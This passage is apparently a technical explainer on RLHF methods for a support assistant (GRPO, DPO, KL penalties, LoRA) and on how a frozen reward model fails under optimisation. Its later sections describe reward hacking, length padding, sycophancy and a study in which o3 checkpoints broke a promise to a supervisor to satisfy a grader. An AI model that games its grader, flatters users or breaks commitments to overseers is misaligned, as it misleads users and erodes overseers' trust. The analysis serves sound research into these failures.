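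The derivation also assumes that the samples come from the reference policy. If an online program samples from the current policy and applies the same weights every round, the exponential weights multiply across rounds. Ten exact rounds at $\beta = 1$ would end at the optimum for $\beta = 0.1$, with odds of about 2,400 to one in favour of promising a refund. To prevent this, the program can multiply each weight by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the sample. This correction becomes noisy when the two policies differ a lot.

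In matched-budget experiments on Qwen3 models, Fan found that reward-weighted training performed about as well as standard methods. Methods with equally detailed reward signals also produced nearly identical updates when the samples covered the good answers, but their updates differed when the samples didn't.

### Policy gradients: PPO and GRPO

Policy-gradient methods increase the average reward directly. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

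$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)] = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

The program can estimate the right-hand side from samples, but using the raw scores makes the estimate noisy. If every reply scored between 8 and 10, each sample would push its reply's probability up strongly, and the policy would improve only through the small differences between those pushes. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from each score. This doesn't change the average gradient, because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ averages to zero over the policy's own samples. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage.

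PPO's baseline is the critic's prediction, which changes from token to token, so tokens in the same reply can have different advantages. The critic is often as large as the policy, and *DeepSeekMath* notes that it is hard to train when only the last token receives a score.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic. It samples a group of $G$ replies to the same message and compares each score with the rest of the group:

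$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The four scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.27, so the advantages are 1.18 for the refund promise, 0.39 for the repair instructions, 0 for the question about the order number and −1.57 for the blunt refusal. Every token in a reply gets the same advantage, so even a polite greeting at the start of the refusal gets −1.57. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the convention for the standard deviation affects the result. Dividing the sum of squares by $G-1$ instead of $G$ would give advantages of 1.02, 0.34, 0 and −1.36.

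The strongest push in this group is away from the refusal, and neither imitation rule provides such a push. It seems to help. *DeepSeekMath* found that GRPO beat online imitation of correct answers, and credits coefficients that vary with the score and can be negative. Its full run trained a 7-billion-parameter model with 64 answers per question and a learned reward model. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. Lambert notes that GRPO runs often use many more samples per prompt than PPO runs, because the group is the only source of the baseline. The extra sampling therefore uses some of the compute saved by dropping the critic.

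### Near-ties get full weight

Now suppose the reward model can barely tell the four replies apart, and shrink all the differences between their scores a hundredfold:

| Reply | Score | Weight at β = 1 | GRPO advantage | Near-tie score | Weight at β = 1 | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund promise | 2.0 | 0.62 | 1.18 | 0.515 | 0.25 | 1.17 |
| Repair instructions | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.505 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
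| Order number | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Blunt refusal | −1.5 | 0.02 | −1.57 | 0.480 | 0.25 | −1.56 |

When the scores are nearly tied, the exponential weights become almost equal, so training roughly imitates the reference policy and barely changes the assistant. The GRPO advantages hardly change, and they differ only because programs add a small constant, here 0.0001, to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the original scores correspond to a 97% chance that staff would prefer the refund promise to the refusal. The near-tie scores correspond to a 51% chance, yet GRPO makes an update of almost the same size. Imitating the best reply has the same weakness, since a reply needs a lead of only 0.01 to be selected.

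The problem is clearest in groups of two. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division leaves only the sign of the difference, so the higher-scoring reply gets +1 and the other −1, however much their scores differ.

This problem is probably worst with learned reward models, because their scores contain noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise. When the replies to a prompt are about equally good, most of the variation between scores is noise, and the division scales it up to the size of a real difference in quality. In the paper's tests with a Bradley–Terry reward model, removing the division raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its score on creative-writing prompts from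 61.1 to 68.1. It made little difference on mathematics problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related lower bound on the noise in GRPO's gradient for a prompt. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards.

In the worst case, the run fails. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained language models to recommend items, with a reward equal to the share of up to 40 people who had named the item. If one recommendation in a group matched a single person's choice and the rest matched nobody's, it earned as large an advantage as a unanimous choice could. One run diverged after about 850 steps, with the KL rising from 0.6 to 47. A different model trained normally under the same scaling once the researchers also controlled output length, so divergence is not typical. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a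 similar failure in agents on long tasks. When every attempt in a group failed, a tiny auxiliary reward supplied most of the variation, and removing the division was enough to prevent the collapse.

Evidence on the other side comes mainly from tasks with clean rewards. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps and found that removing the division improved accuracy by no more than the difference between random seeds. There is also an argument for dividing, since Razin and colleagues prove that without some rescaling the gradient vanishes as the variance of the rewards falls.

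For the shop, a reasonable compromise is to subtract the group's mean but divide by a fixed number, such as the standard deviation measured before the run. The near-tie advantages would then be about a hundredth of their original size. Adam, the optimiser that most such programs use, rescales the overall gradient but preserves the relative weight of each message in a batch. Messages with clearly different reward scores within their group would therefore count for more.

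GRPO also divides each reply's loss by its number of tokens, which can distort the updates because a bad reply gets a smaller penalty per token if it is longer. The refusal's advantage of −1.57 comes to −0.031 per token over 50 tokens and −0.008 over 200. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that this encourages long wrong answers, and that five popular open-source implementations of PPO contain the same division. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead and drops the division by the standard deviation, and wrong answers became much shorter with it.

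### Online preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from pairs and needs neither a critic nor an advantage. It starts from the KL-penalised optimum, rearranged to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The unknown $Z(x)$ cancels in the difference between two replies to the same message. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

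$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

DPO usually trains on a stored set of human choices. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) uses it that way to prepare a policy before online training. In the online version, the program samples several replies from the current policy, ranks them with the frozen reward model, and trains on the best ($y_w$) and worst ($y_l$). In the example, these are the refund promise and the blunt refusal. The KL penalty is built into the loss, and the program can score and rank all the replies before it starts the update.

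But ranking discards the size of the score difference. At the start the policy equals the reference, so $m = 0$ and every pair gets a coefficient of $0.5\beta$ on the winner and $-0.5\beta$ on the loser, whether the scores differ by 3.5 or by 0.035. The loss also keeps falling as $m$ grows, so if the reward model always ranks a pair the same way, no finite margin minimises the loss and $\beta$ no longer sets a definite stopping point.

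The program avoids both problems if it uses the reward model's implied probability $p = \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ as a soft label, with the loss $-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$. This loss is lowest when $m$ equals the difference in scores, as it does for $\pi^*$. The starting coefficient becomes $(p - 0.5)\beta$, which is $0.47\beta$ for the original pair and $0.009\beta$ for the near-tie.

### From the coefficient to the adapter

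Whichever rule supplies the coefficient, ordinary backpropagation carries it into the adapter. For one adapted layer, let $u$ be the layer's input and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The coefficient is a factor of $g$, so doubling a reply's advantage doubles its contribution to $g$. With $W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, g\,(Au)^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B^{\top} g\, u^{\top}.$$

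*Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expressions without the scaling factor. The gradient for $A$ contains the factor $B$, which starts at zero, so its gradient is zero in the first update and only $B$ changes. If $A$ also started at zero, neither matrix would ever change, so $A$ starts at random values.

Suppose a rank-1 adapter with two inputs and two outputs has $\alpha/r = 1$ and $A = (0.5, -0.2)$, with $u = (2, 1)$ and $g = (-0.3, 0.1)$. Then $Au = 0.8$, and the gradient for $B$ is $(-0.24, 0.08)$. A plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves $B$ from zero to $(0.024, -0.008)$. If $u$ and $g$ are the same at the next step, $B^{\top}g = -0.008$ and the gradient for $A$ is $(-0.016, -0.008)$, about a fourteenth as large as the gradient for $B$. Adam largely removes this difference in step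 size, because it divides each entry's step by the recent size of that entry's gradient.

The first update has no KL penalty because the policy and the reference are still identical, which makes every log-ratio zero. The reward model's scores alone determine its direction. How far later updates can move the policy depends partly on the adapter's rank and the learning rate. Thinking Machines recommends a higher learning rate for LoRA than for full fine-tuning.

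### Stale samples and clipping

Sampling replies takes time, so programs often make several updates from each batch. After the first update, the replies come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO and GRPO correct for this with the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the program sampled it, $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)$, and limit the correction by maximising

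$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

In an example with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in the refund promise has an advantage of 1.18. If earlier updates on the same batch have raised the token's probability from 0.10 to 0.15, the ratio is 1.5. The clipped term is then smaller and constant, so the token's gradient is zero. For a token in the refusal, the gradient becomes zero once the ratio drops below 0.8. But if an update has made that token more likely, the unclipped term applies and the gradient still pushes its probability down. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the resulting coefficient as the ratio times the advantage, multiplied by an indicator that is zero when clipping applies.

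Clipping discourages large changes relative to the last batch, but it does not keep the policy near the reference. Ten batches that each raised a probability by 20% would multiply it by about six. Sun and colleagues make this point when explaining why PPO still needs protection against reward hacking over many rounds. *DeepSeekMath* updated the policy only once per batch, so the ratio was always 1 and clipping had no effect.

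Staleness is greater in asynchronous training, where some machines generate replies while others update the policy. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (*A Comedy of Estimators*, 2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20. Training was unstable without a KL penalty. They tried four ways of adding one, and two of them made training stable.

### Where the KL penalty goes

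Where the program applies the KL penalty changes what the policy learns. It can subtract the penalty from the reward as a plain number, as PPO does, or add the penalty to the loss and differentiate it, as GRPO does.

Either way, the program has to estimate the KL from samples. Three estimators are common, known as K1, K2 and K3. With $\ell = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for a sampled token or reply,

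$$K_1 = \ell, \qquad K_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2, \qquad K_3 = e^{-\ell} - 1 + \ell.$$

In the earlier example, the assistant has two possible replies and has gone from promising refunds 10% of the time to 50%, so the true KL is 0.51. K1 is 1.61 for a refund promise and −0.59 for repair instructions, which averages 0.51. K3 is 0.81 and 0.21 for the same replies, which also averages 0.51. K3 is a good choice for charting the KL because it is never negative and varies less than K1. K2 averages 0.73, which is too high.

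An estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. The KL depends on the policy both through the log-ratio of each reply and through how often the policy produces that reply. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that automatic differentiation of a sampled estimate captures only the log-ratio part. In the example, the correct gradient with respect to the promise's logit (the network's raw output for that reply) is 0.55. The four combinations that Shah and colleagues tested compare as follows:

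| Estimator | Placed in | Gradient in the example | Training runs by Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | 0.55 | Stable, best scores |
| K1 | Loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | 0.15 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | 0.40 | Stable, lower scores |

Putting K1 in the loss adds noise but has no average effect at any $\beta$. K3 in the reward can push the adapter in the wrong direction. Suppose the rate of refund promises had fallen from 10% to 5%. The penalty should then favour promises, but K3 is 0.31 for a promise and 0.001 for repair instructions, so subtracting it from the reward makes promises even rarer.

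K3 in the loss, GRPO's standard choice, has a milder bias. Tang and Munos show that its gradient is that of the KL with the two policies swapped, so training settles on a different optimum, $\beta\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If each reply is treated as a single choice, the refund rate would be 32% instead of 23% at $\beta = 1$, and 91% instead of more than 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$. If a shop computed $\beta$ from the usual formula, its assistant would behave differently than planned.

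K2, by contrast, has the wrong value but the right gradient when used in the loss, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) summarises. Sahoo and colleagues use a squared log-ratio of this kind to train LoRA adapters online against a learned reward. For replies of many tokens, though, Tang and Munos warn that any penalty computed token by token in the loss misses part of the gradient, because it ignores how an early token changes the KL of later ones. Placing K1 in the reward and summing it over the reply accounts for this effect. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) offers a less noisy unbiased alternative that averages over the possible next tokens at each position instead of using only the sampled one.

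It is less clear how much this matters for a reward model like the shop's. Shah and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics with an answer checker. At $\beta = 0.05$ on Qwen2.5-7B, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training data. Sun and colleagues trained LoRA adapters with PPO against a learned reward model. With the penalty in the reward, K3 had a win rate of 49.0% against an older OpenAI model, compared with 46.7% for K1, and training did not collapse. However, they ran only about 100 steps with a weak coefficient of 0.02, which may not have been enough for the bias to do damage.

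The penalty's placement also changes the effect of GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If the penalty is in the loss, the division rescales the scores but not the penalty, so the effective coefficient for each message is $\beta$ times the standard deviation of its scores. At *DeepSeekMath*'s setting of 0.04, that is 0.051 for the original four replies and 0.0005 for the near-ties. The penalty therefore restrains the policy least on messages where the reward model's scores differ least. Subtracting the penalty from the scores before the division rescales both together, but in a near-tie the division may then mostly magnify differences in the penalty. Dividing by a fixed number avoids both problems.

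Some recipes leave the penalty out. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* sets $\beta$ to zero, arguing that a rule-based answer checker is just as accurate after the policy has changed. According to the paper, this reasoning does not extend to a learned reward model, which is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on. Anyone who copies settings from a mathematics recipe should therefore check $\beta$ first.

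## Why a fixed reward model becomes a worse guide

The shop's reward model may agree with staff on 75% of the starting assistant's replies and on far fewer by the end of the run, even though the reward model's weights have not changed. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four ways in which optimising a measure can break its link with the goal. In a regressional failure, selecting for high scores also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. In an extremal failure, optimisation reaches a region where the earlier relation between score and quality no longer holds. A causal failure occurs when the optimiser changes something that was correlated with quality but did not cause it. An adversarial failure occurs when an agent with its own goals exploits the measure.

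The four kinds of failure often occur together, and a single bad reply can involve several. They are still worth separating because regressional failure only makes training less productive than it looks, while the others can make the assistant worse.

### Selecting for noise

Suppose each score is the reply's true quality plus an error unrelated to quality. Perhaps a few good replies in the staff's comparisons happened to mention the warehouse, and the reward model now adds 0.7 to any reply that does. Scoring the reply again doesn't average this error out, because a frozen model gives the same reply the same score. A reply can score highly because it is good or because its error raises the score, and the top replies usually score highly for both reasons.

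Gao and colleagues give the formula for how much of a high score is real. Let $X$ be true quality and $Z$ the error, independent of each other and normally distributed, and measure everything from the average. If the score is $X + Z = u$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=u] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\;u.$$

The fraction of a proxy gain that is true gain equals quality's share of the variance in scores. With a true variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5, that fraction is two thirds, so a proxy gain of 3 means a true gain of 2, and the remaining 1 comes from noise. The shop would get a proxy gain of roughly 3 by taking the best of 64 replies.

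This effect can't make true reward fall, because the formula is a straight line whose slope is always positive. Each extra point of proxy reward adds two thirds of a point of true reward. More noise flattens the line, and with a noise variance of 9, each point adds only a tenth of a point. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall in their experiments, so they concluded that either the noise broke these assumptions or there was another kind of failure.

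*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, calls regressional failure the easiest kind to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the right discount. For the shop, the discount changes the ranking of replies only if some scores are noisier than others, because multiplying every score by two thirds leaves the same reply on top. A reply that scores 3.0 with a noise variance of 0.5 has an expected quality of 2.0, while one that scores 2.8 with a noise variance of 0.1 has an expected quality of 2.5. The shop can't tell from a frozen model's single score which case applies.

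Noise also makes reward drift harder to measure. Across ordinary replies in this example, the correlation between score and quality is 0.82. Among the winners of many best-of-64 draws, the scores are much closer together and the correlation is only about 0.5, even though each extra point of score still predicts two thirds of a point more quality. A lower correlation among highly selected replies therefore doesn't prove that the reward model has started to extrapolate badly.

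### Leaving the training data

*Embedded Agency* compares moving from regressional to extremal failure with moving from interpolation to extrapolation. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the measure is a straight-line approximation to the goal that is accurate near the observations and increasingly wrong further from them.

Reply length gives a simple version. Suppose the true quality of a support reply is $2\ell - \ell^2/2$, where $\ell$ is its length in hundreds of words. Quality then rises up to 200 words and falls afterwards. Nearly all the replies in the staff's comparisons have around 75 words, where longer is better, and the reward model learns the straight line that fits there, $0.28 + 1.25\ell$:

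| Length of reply | Score | True quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 words | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.00 |
| 100 words | 1.53 | 1.50 | 0.03 |
| 200 words | 2.78 | 2.00 | 0.78 |
| 300 words | 4.03 | 1.50 | 2.53 |
| 400 words | 5.28 | 0.00 | 5.28 |

Nothing in this table changes during training. The error that matters to the shop, however, is an average over the replies that the assistant actually sends:

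$$\text{average error} = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\big|r(x,y) - q(x,y)\big|,$$

where $q$ is true quality. The reward model fixes $r$ and the world fixes $q$, but training changes $\pi$. At first the assistant puts nearly all its probability on the first two rows, where the error is negligible. Longer replies score higher, so training moves probability down the table, and after 200 words each step down raises the score and lowers the quality. A constant function has acquired a growing error because the program evaluates it in different places.

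Gao and colleagues expect this mechanism to be the main cause of the fall in gold reward they measured. They also mention seeing optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. Real reward models may not extrapolate in a straight line, though. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found a strong linear relation between score and length for short responses, a flatter one for longer responses, and in some cases a slight decline for the longest. With a score like that, padding would eventually stop raising the reward, though perhaps only at lengths well beyond what a reader would want.

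Ackermann and colleagues built an example small enough to plot. Each "response" is a point on a plane, the true reward is a bumpy surface over that plane, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. The starting policy samples points around the centre, and the reward model is trained on comparisons between them. The reward model ranked pairs from the starting policy well. As the policy moved, the reward model's accuracy on pairs from the current policy dropped quickly, and the true reward rose and then fell. Four hidden units are too few to represent the whole surface, so this is the limited-capacity case that their theory describes.

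*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) provides some evidence from language models too. It compared a frozen reward model with one continually adapted to the current policy's responses, and the adapted one led to faster training and higher true reward. We would expect this if unfamiliar responses made the frozen model less accurate, although the adaptation may have helped in other ways.

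### Heavy tails and the limits of the KL penalty

The KL penalty is the usual protection against extrapolation, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that it can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

A distribution of scores has a heavy tail if extreme scores become rare more slowly than any exponential function would require:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty} e^{tT}\,\Pr(r > T) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t>0.$$

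Suppose that, among the reference policy's replies, the chance of a score above $T$ is $T^{-2}$ for large $T$. One reply in a hundred scores above 10, and one in a trillion scores above a million. Now let a new policy copy the reference policy except that, with probability 0.0001, it sends a reply that scores about a million. Its mean proxy reward rises by about $0.0001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 100$. The KL divergence is approximately

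$$0.0001 \times \ln\frac{0.0001}{10^{-12}} \approx 0.002 \text{ nats}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gains 100 points of reward and incurs a penalty of 0.0002. If it instead moves a probability of one in a million to replies that score a hundred million, it gains the same 100 points with a KL divergence of about 0.00002 nats, which is a penalty of about 0.000002. Because the logarithm in the KL divergence grows so slowly, the policy can always get the same reward with a smaller penalty by moving probability to rarer replies with more extreme scores.

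Kwa and colleagues assume that the proxy reward is true reward plus error, and that its distribution under the reference policy is heavy-tailed with a finite mean. They also assume that the reward depends only on the finished text and that generating a token simply adds it to that text, as in a language model. Then, for any target for the proxy reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy meets both. If true reward is light-tailed, meaning extreme values are exponentially rare, the policy's true reward approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's as its KL goes to zero. Error and true reward don't have to be independent for this to hold.

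"Catastrophic" here means that an enormous proxy reward comes with no real improvement. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal determines which form applies.

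Heavy tails also break the formula for the KL-penalised optimum. That formula weights each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$, and under a heavy tail the average weight is infinite at every $\beta$, so no optimum exists. Tang, Chen and He's bound on reward drift is a more useful warning sign than the KL. Its policy factor, the square root of the average squared probability ratio, is about 100 for the policy above, even though the KL is 0.002. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes limiting a related quantity, the Rényi divergence, instead of the KL. The order-2 version is the logarithm of that average squared ratio, about 9.2 nats here. The paper proves that such a limit keeps reward inflation bounded, but the proof covers tails that fall off faster than the $T^{-2}$ in this example.

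#### Light tails

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reference policy's scores are light-tailed, a small KL divergence guarantees a small change in mean reward. For example, if the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the mean by $m$ requires a KL divergence of at least $m^2/2$ nats. A gain of 100 would require at least 5,000 nats, and 0.002 nats would allow a gain of at most about 0.06. They also prove that if error and true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without bound as $\beta$ falls to zero.

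They then looked at the tails of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, as were the Pythia model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but its scores on Llama's text are more relevant to training.

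Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring texts with a method designed for finding adversarial prompts. The best text scored 2.24, while the chat model's ordinary output averaged 0.33, and the chat model's log-probability for that text was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of average reward, but its KL divergence from the chat model would be 13.35 nats. This is the opposite of the heavy-tailed case, where a policy can gain a lot of reward with little divergence.

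The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out a heavy tail elsewhere. The theorems also don't show that training would find the bad policy if one existed. A run that sampled ten million replies from the reference policy would have about a one in 100,000 chance of seeing a one-in-a-trillion reply, so training would have to reach it through intermediate replies that also scored well. For a shop with a reward model of this kind, heavy tails are probably a smaller danger than ordinary extrapolation, and capping the scores would remove them. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can do harm where the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading, but the stakes in support replies are not heavy-tailed.

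#### Over-optimisation without heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, even if reward models have light tails. The features that produce large errors may also make replies worse. An example from Kwa and colleagues shows how little dependence is needed. True quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Replies with quality between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other replies get no error. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality.

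If we keep only the replies that score above 1, their average quality is 0.74, but it falls to 0.32 if we raise the cut-off to 4. Only about three replies in 100,000 are good enough to deserve a score above 4. Mediocre replies score that high through lucky errors nearly 600 times as often, so they make up most of what we keep. Stricter selection makes the replies worse here, even without a heavy tail or bias in the errors, because the reward model is less reliable on some replies than on others. The shop's reward model will probably be uneven in this way, since its staff will have judged far more replies of some types than of others.

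### Length and flattery

A causal failure can happen at ordinary scores and lengths. Suppose informative replies in the shop's data average 120 words and uninformative ones 60, and staff prefer the informative ones. Informativeness causes both the length and the preference, so the reward model can predict the preferred reply from its length. During training, the assistant then learns to add 60 words of apology and reassurance to an empty reply. The score rises, but the reply is no more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this metric manipulation, because the optimiser changes the measure without changing what caused it. Gao and colleagues also use length as their example, and they expect causal failure to produce curves similar to those of regressional failure.

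*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) studied RLHF in three settings and found that longer responses accounted for most of the improvement in reward. Replacing the reward model with a score based purely on length still reproduced most of the downstream gains over the starting models. Whether the longer responses really were better or the evaluations shared the reward model's bias toward length, the learned reward did only slightly better than a measure of length.

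The correlation may come from the annotators as well as from the texts. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators unconsciously associate longer responses with more thorough ones. In that case the reward model has accurately learned labels that are wrong, and training it on more of the same comparisons would reinforce the error. Checking it against a gold reward model trained on those labels wouldn't reveal the error either.

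A similar problem arises with flattery. Most customers who state a fact about their order are right, so good replies usually agree with them. But training the assistant to agree more often doesn't change how often customers are right.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimising a fixed reward increases agreement with false beliefs. Take a customer who writes, wrongly, that the warranty covers water damage. Let $p$ be the probability that the reference policy agrees, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing and its correcting replies. At the KL-penalised optimum, the probability of agreeing changes by

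$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}, \qquad Z = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0.$$

Suppose the reference policy agrees 20% of the time, and agreeing replies score 1.5 while corrections score 1.0. The optimal policy agrees 40% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ and 97% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, a policy that already gives the right answer almost every time moves much less. Starting from 1%, agreement would rise only to 2.7% at $\beta = 0.5$, but stronger optimisation at $\beta = 0.1$ would still raise it to 60%.

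Average scores alone do not always predict whether agreement will become more or less common. Suppose corrections score 1.2, while agreeing replies score 0.8 nine times in ten and 3.0 otherwise, for a lower average of 1.02. Under a very strong penalty of $\beta = 5$, agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 19.6%. At $\beta = 0.5$ it rises to 50%, because the exponential weights favour the few agreeing replies that score 3.0. In a short trial with a strong penalty, the reward model would have appeared to discourage flattery.

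Shapira and colleagues attribute the reward gap to raters who favour replies that affirm a person's stance. In their experiments these gaps were common, and their direction predicted the direction of behavioural drift.

### A policy that models its grader

The failures described so far don't require the policy to represent the reward model. The assistant produces a padded or flattering reply by chance, the reply scores well, and the update makes it more likely. In an adversarial failure, the policy treats the evaluator itself as something to manipulate. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from amplifying surface features such as length.

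Reinforcement learning could plausibly produce the second type. A model that works out what the grader will check, and then does that, scores well on nearly all of thousands of varied tasks, and updates reinforce whatever computation led to the high scores. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this model behaves exactly like one that is trying to do the task, so both receive the same reward.

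In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished models that follow the grader from models that follow their developers by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, using thousands of documents in all. In one set, the documents say that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps these preferences. A model that follows its developers should do roughly the opposite of one that follows the grader. They avoided the simpler method of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise the test and respond to that instead.

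They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, and then can finish its coding task only by using it. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
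|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended mostly on what it expected the grader to reward. The same trend appeared with neutral matters of coding style, such as single or double quotes. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader when it conflicted with users, leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other authorities, the results changed comparatively little during the run. This makes it less likely that the trend arose simply because later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better.

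This is limited evidence about frozen reward models. The o3 reward did not come from a single frozen preference model, and coding tasks often contain visible clues about the grading, such as unit tests, which a customer's message lacks. The results come from one run of one model family, mostly on short tasks, and the method took a lot of tuning before it worked reliably. When tested on models known to favour a particular party, the method usually identified the right one, but on three of four evaluations it rated a model trained to please users as slightly favouring the grader.

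Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their experiments, because their models were too weak, and they warned that their results might not extrapolate to models capable of adversarial strategies. A short run with a small adapter on support messages seems unlikely to create a grader-seeking policy from nothing, but it could inherit one from the starting model. Højmark and colleagues tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, as released, on short Python tasks. Its coding style shifted by an average of 33 percentage points towards the style they had taught it that the grader preferred. In a copy that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests, the shift was 86 points. A team that starts from a model with a long history of reinforcement learning may therefore start with a grader-seeking policy.

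### When the messages change

New messages can cause reward drift without any change in the assistant or the KL, as in the shop's subscription launch. Suppose the reward model always scores a refund promise one point above repair instructions, whatever the date of purchase, while staff follow the thirty-day rule. In the comparison data, 10% of refund requests came after the deadline, so the reward model scored the right reply higher 90% of the time. The shop holds a large sale in November, and by January 60% of refund requests are late. The reward model now scores the right reply higher only 40% of the time.

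The reward model's average loss on these pairs rises from 0.41 to 0.91. A model that gave both replies the same score would have a loss of 0.69, so the shop would now do better on refunds with that model. Manheim and Garrabrant call this pattern a change in regime, in which the relation between measure and goal differs on the two sides of a boundary. Here the boundary is day thirty, and the customers push the system across it, whereas in their account optimisation does.

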